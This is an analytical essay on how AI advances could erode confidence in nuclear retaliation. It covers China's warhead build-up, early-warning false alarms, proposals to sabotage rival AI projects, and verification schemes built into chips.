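Fear of a disarming strike can do harm even if nobody can carry one out. In Powell's model, states worry about a rival's gains when the rival could profit by using force. Leaders who merely suspect that their deterrent is failing have the same worry. A Chinese government in that position would have to treat an American lead in robotics or chip design as a threat to China's survival, even though the lead might only make Americans richer.

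RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise about the race to AGI. Participants' views on whether the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage affected how seriously they considered responses that could destabilise US-China relations.

The simplest response to doubt is to build more weapons. Suppose a government wants 30 warheads to survive a first strike. If it expects 10 percent to survive, it needs 300. If it starts to fear that only 3 percent would survive, it needs 1,000, even if its rival's weapons haven't changed. The rival then sees 700 new warheads and has to judge their purpose.

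A government can also plan to launch before the enemy's warheads arrive. This makes false alarms more dangerous, especially when leaders already fear an attack. Suppose an early-warning system always detects a real attack but also raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. In calm times, leaders might put the daily chance of an attack at one in a million, so an alarm would mean only about a 0.1 percent chance that missiles were coming. In a crisis, they might put the daily chance at one in 1,000, and the same alarm would mean about a 50 percent chance. If they also believed that their rival had just learned to find their submarines, they might put it at one in 100, and the same alarm would mean about a 91 percent chance.

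In 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction. Horowitz fears that a future Petrov might trust an AI system too much to question its warning, or that nobody would be on duty. Since there have been no large nuclear attacks to learn from, engineers would have to train the system on simulated ones, which makes strange errors more likely. But he also points out that AI could recognise a launch sooner, giving leaders more minutes to think.

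Horowitz mainly argues that the more confident states are in their ability to retaliate, the less likely they are to use AI in dangerous ways. North Korea or Pakistan might be tempted to automate parts of their nuclear forces because they fear a sudden attack, while the United States can keep older, slower procedures. Horowitz admits that there is very little evidence yet. Armed forces also have good reasons to resist automation, since they want their weapons to work and leaders hate losing control over whether a war escalates. The American and Chinese presidents agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons.

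Authoritarian leaders may be more tempted to use AI in military command. Horowitz suggests that they could see it as a way to remove unreliable officers from the chain of command. Xi Jinping, who distrusts his generals, might want a system that only he controls.

Other precautions risk more ordinary accidents. Winter-Levy mentions crews driving missile trucks faster to evade satellites, and commanders sending fewer messages to avoid interception. China took a similar risk after its 1969 border clashes with the Soviet Union. According to Zhang, it rushed the warhead for its DF-3 missile into production before testing the design.

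### China's build-up

China's recent nuclear expansion is the best available test of how doubt affects deterrence. Zhang, who draws on many Chinese-language sources, estimates that China had about 290 warheads in 2019, most of them on missiles that couldn't reach the continental United States. Since then, China has more than doubled its arsenal, built some 320 silos and begun preparing to launch on warning.

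Zhang argues that China has always built its nuclear force against whichever country its leaders saw as the main enemy. The force of the 1980s could hit Soviet cities but could barely reach the United States, which was then almost an ally. After 2011, Chinese leaders began to see the United States as their main enemy, and they worried that its counterforce weapons and missile defences could together prevent Chinese retaliation. We would expect a state that had stopped trusting its deterrent to behave this way.

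But AI can't have been the main cause. Zhang dates the decision about the scale of the new force to Xi's military reforms of 2015 and 2016, before modern AI chatbots existed. China doesn't seem to have sped up its buildup recently out of alarm about AI either. Kristensen and colleagues quote a Pentagon finding that slower production kept China's stockpile in the low 600s through 2024, while governments were becoming much more concerned about AI. This is weak evidence, since a factory problem or the purge of officers could also have slowed production.

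China probably has motives besides survival. American officials suspect it wants parity with the United States or a better way to coerce its neighbours. The Pentagon also thinks China is probably developing weapons with yields below 10 kilotons, which would be more useful in a limited regional war than for destroying American cities after a first strike. Zhang's explanation fits the silos and the early-warning system better than these smaller weapons.

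The build-up also shows how long a large repair can take. Ten years after Xi's reforms, China is still filling its silos. Pimpale estimated that a state with a sufficient AI lead would need two to five years to develop a usable first-strike capability. China would be in serious trouble if it needed ten years to respond, but it could probably respond faster, because it wasn't facing an emergency during this build-up and can add decoys or change its patrols much sooner than it can build a new missile force.

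A shortage of nuclear material could also limit a faster response. Kristensen and colleagues say that China has enough for roughly 1,000 warheads by 2030 but would need to produce more to go far beyond that. By some estimates, two new reactors could supply over 330 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year, enough for about 80 warheads at four kilograms each. China says the reactors are purely civilian. Zhang considers material a weaker constraint than people often assume.

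### Reactions to Golden Dome

Golden Dome has also made China and Russia doubt whether they could retaliate, or at least given them a reason to say they doubt it. In May 2025 the two governments issued a joint statement calling the project deeply destabilising. China's foreign ministry also urged Washington to abandon it. In his original order, Trump asked for interceptors in orbit and ways to defeat missiles before launch, so both governments could plausibly see the project as part of a first-strike capability.

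So far, this reaction has been mostly verbal. Putin presented Russia's most unusual weapons, including the Poseidon drone, in 2018, long before Golden Dome. He described them as an answer to American missile defences, which the United States had been free to expand since leaving the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. China had also settled the scale of its build-up long before Trump announced Golden Dome, but Zhang expects the final size of China's force to depend heavily on which defences and counterforce weapons the United States builds.

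Other causes make it harder to isolate the effect of Golden Dome or AI. Choi (2026), in *China's nuclear stockpile growing as disarmament era ends*, reports SIPRI's view that China may be deploying more of its warheads, while the expiry of New START has removed the last limits on American and Russian forces. The treaty would have expired in 2026 regardless of developments in AI.

There is fairly good evidence that states build more weapons and shorten their decision times when they doubt their ability to retaliate. The evidence doesn't yet show that AI has caused much of this doubt. AI could cause more in future by making interceptors cheaper and hidden launchers easier to find, which would worsen fears that China and Russia already have.

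### Threatening to sabotage AI projects

One proposal for stopping any country from getting too far ahead in AI is what Hendrycks and colleagues call mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. They expect great powers to deter each other from seeking sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage any project that comes close. The sabotage could range from secretly spoiling a training run (the long computation that produces an AI model) to physically attacking data centres.

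Sabotaging the leader's AI development could give the lagging state more time, though it would not make that state's submarines harder to find. In the earlier example where AI cut the development of a new threat from ten years to two, the lagging state was exposed for four years. Sabotage would have to delay the leader by four years to close that gap, but a single ruined training run would probably delay it by a few months.

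Mazarr doubts that MAIM's threat is credible, because neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Neither side would have an obvious point at which to attack, and intelligence about a rival's progress would be unreliable. If spies watched 20 projects, and each project had a 5 percent chance per year of being mistaken for a bid for superintelligence, the chance of at least one false alarm in any year would be 64 percent. Mazarr also argues that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War. Mutual assured destruction kept the peace because neither side could launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM would keep both sides permanently ready to strike first.

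A lagging state wouldn't have to destroy everything, however, and covert sabotage might be easy enough to try even if it achieved little. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma. Both would grow fastest if they cooperated, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons" or the possibility of a preemptive strike to the model makes the competition worse. In Root's later models, shared dangers such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it can give both states a reason to cooperate.

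A state's threat to sabotage a rival's AI project is also most believable while the state's own nuclear arsenal is secure, which is when it needs the threat least. It can then bomb the rival's data centre and expect the rival to think carefully before retaliating. If the rival has already found the state's submarines, the same attack could provoke the disarming strike it was meant to prevent.

### Restraint, resilience and riding out an attack

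Mazarr instead proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also collect better intelligence on AI progress, keep investing to avoid falling far behind, and make its society and AI industry harder to disrupt. For example, companies could disperse and hide important equipment, and utilities could learn to operate with damaged systems. He compares the result to guaranteed retaliation, because an attacker couldn't expect to get away with an attack.

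This would help a state keep the AI industry it needs to repair its deterrent, but it would do less for China's confidence in the meantime. An American promise to leave Chinese data centres alone doesn't cover Chinese submarines, and better American intelligence on China might also help the United States find Chinese missile trucks. The two countries also can't both be sure of staying level if each treats a small lead by the other as a reason to speed up. Mazarr suggests that the leading state should show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Restraint in tracking submarines could reassure China, but China would have no easy way to confirm it.

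RAND has also published a strategy that relies less on promises. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States prepare to avoid disaster however AGI develops, without trying to win the race or slow it down. The United States would strengthen its AI industry against attack and develop ways to counter an enemy's fast-changing AI weapons. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and retaliating afterwards, which removes the need to decide within minutes.

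Of these two strategies, Rideout comes closer to restoring confidence in retaliation, because a state can carry it out alone, without trusting anyone else. China could copy it. But the strategy would work only if the countermeasures arrived in time, and some of them could look threatening. For example, a system that destroys drones hunting American submarines might also be good at destroying the drones that protect Chinese submarines.

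Lalwani recommends cheaper steps that make sense however fast AI improves. Governments could search their own nuclear systems for weaknesses that AI might exploit, and bring AI experts into decisions about nuclear policy. They could also stop describing AI as a wonder weapon that will let the first country to build it dominate all the others. Horowitz favours agreements to keep humans in control of launches and to share information about accidents involving autonomous systems. But he warns that states with insecure arsenals may refuse to give up automatic retaliation, and their agreement would matter most.

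### Promises built into chips

A country leading in AI could promise not to use its lead against other countries' deterrents. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes making such a promise believable by adding a secure processor to every important AI chip. The processor could let outsiders verify what the chip had been doing, or block work that broke agreed rules.

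They describe two kinds of promise. A balance of power guarantee would stop any country from getting too far ahead in AI, for example by capping the computing power used to train a model or requiring leading countries to share their best models. A sovereignty guarantee would let a country get ahead but forbid it from developing technology that undermines other states' nuclear deterrents. Leading countries would much prefer the sovereignty guarantee, since they could keep most of the benefits of AI.

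A believable sovereignty guarantee would restore confidence in retaliation more directly than any of the other proposals, but it would be extremely hard to verify. Aarne and Petrie think states could restrict some known technologies, such as advanced missile defences, without special chips, as the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty once did. To rule out inventions nobody has thought of yet, inspectors would have to monitor a country's whole research system. This might become possible if AI systems running on the special chips did most of the research, but few governments would welcome it.

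Small violations would be the hardest to catch. Aarne and Petrie suggest that inspectors take apart one new chip in every 1,000. This would give them about a 63 percent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 tampered chips, but less than a 10 percent chance of catching a batch of 100. Training a leading AI model in secret would take a very large number of chips, but running finished software that recognises submarines might take very few. A navy could also use old chips with no secure processor. The scheme would therefore be weakest against hidden gains in intelligence analysis, which give a rival the least warning.

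A lagging state might also reject a sovereignty guarantee because the guarantee would let the gap keep growing. By the time someone invented an unforeseen threat to its arsenal, the state would have much less economic and military power to insist on new rules. Aarne and Petrie expect lagging states to demand a balance of power guarantee while they still have some leverage. Pimpale estimates that the American AI lead is only about seven months, which would give China good reason to make that demand now and the United States little reason yet to accept it.
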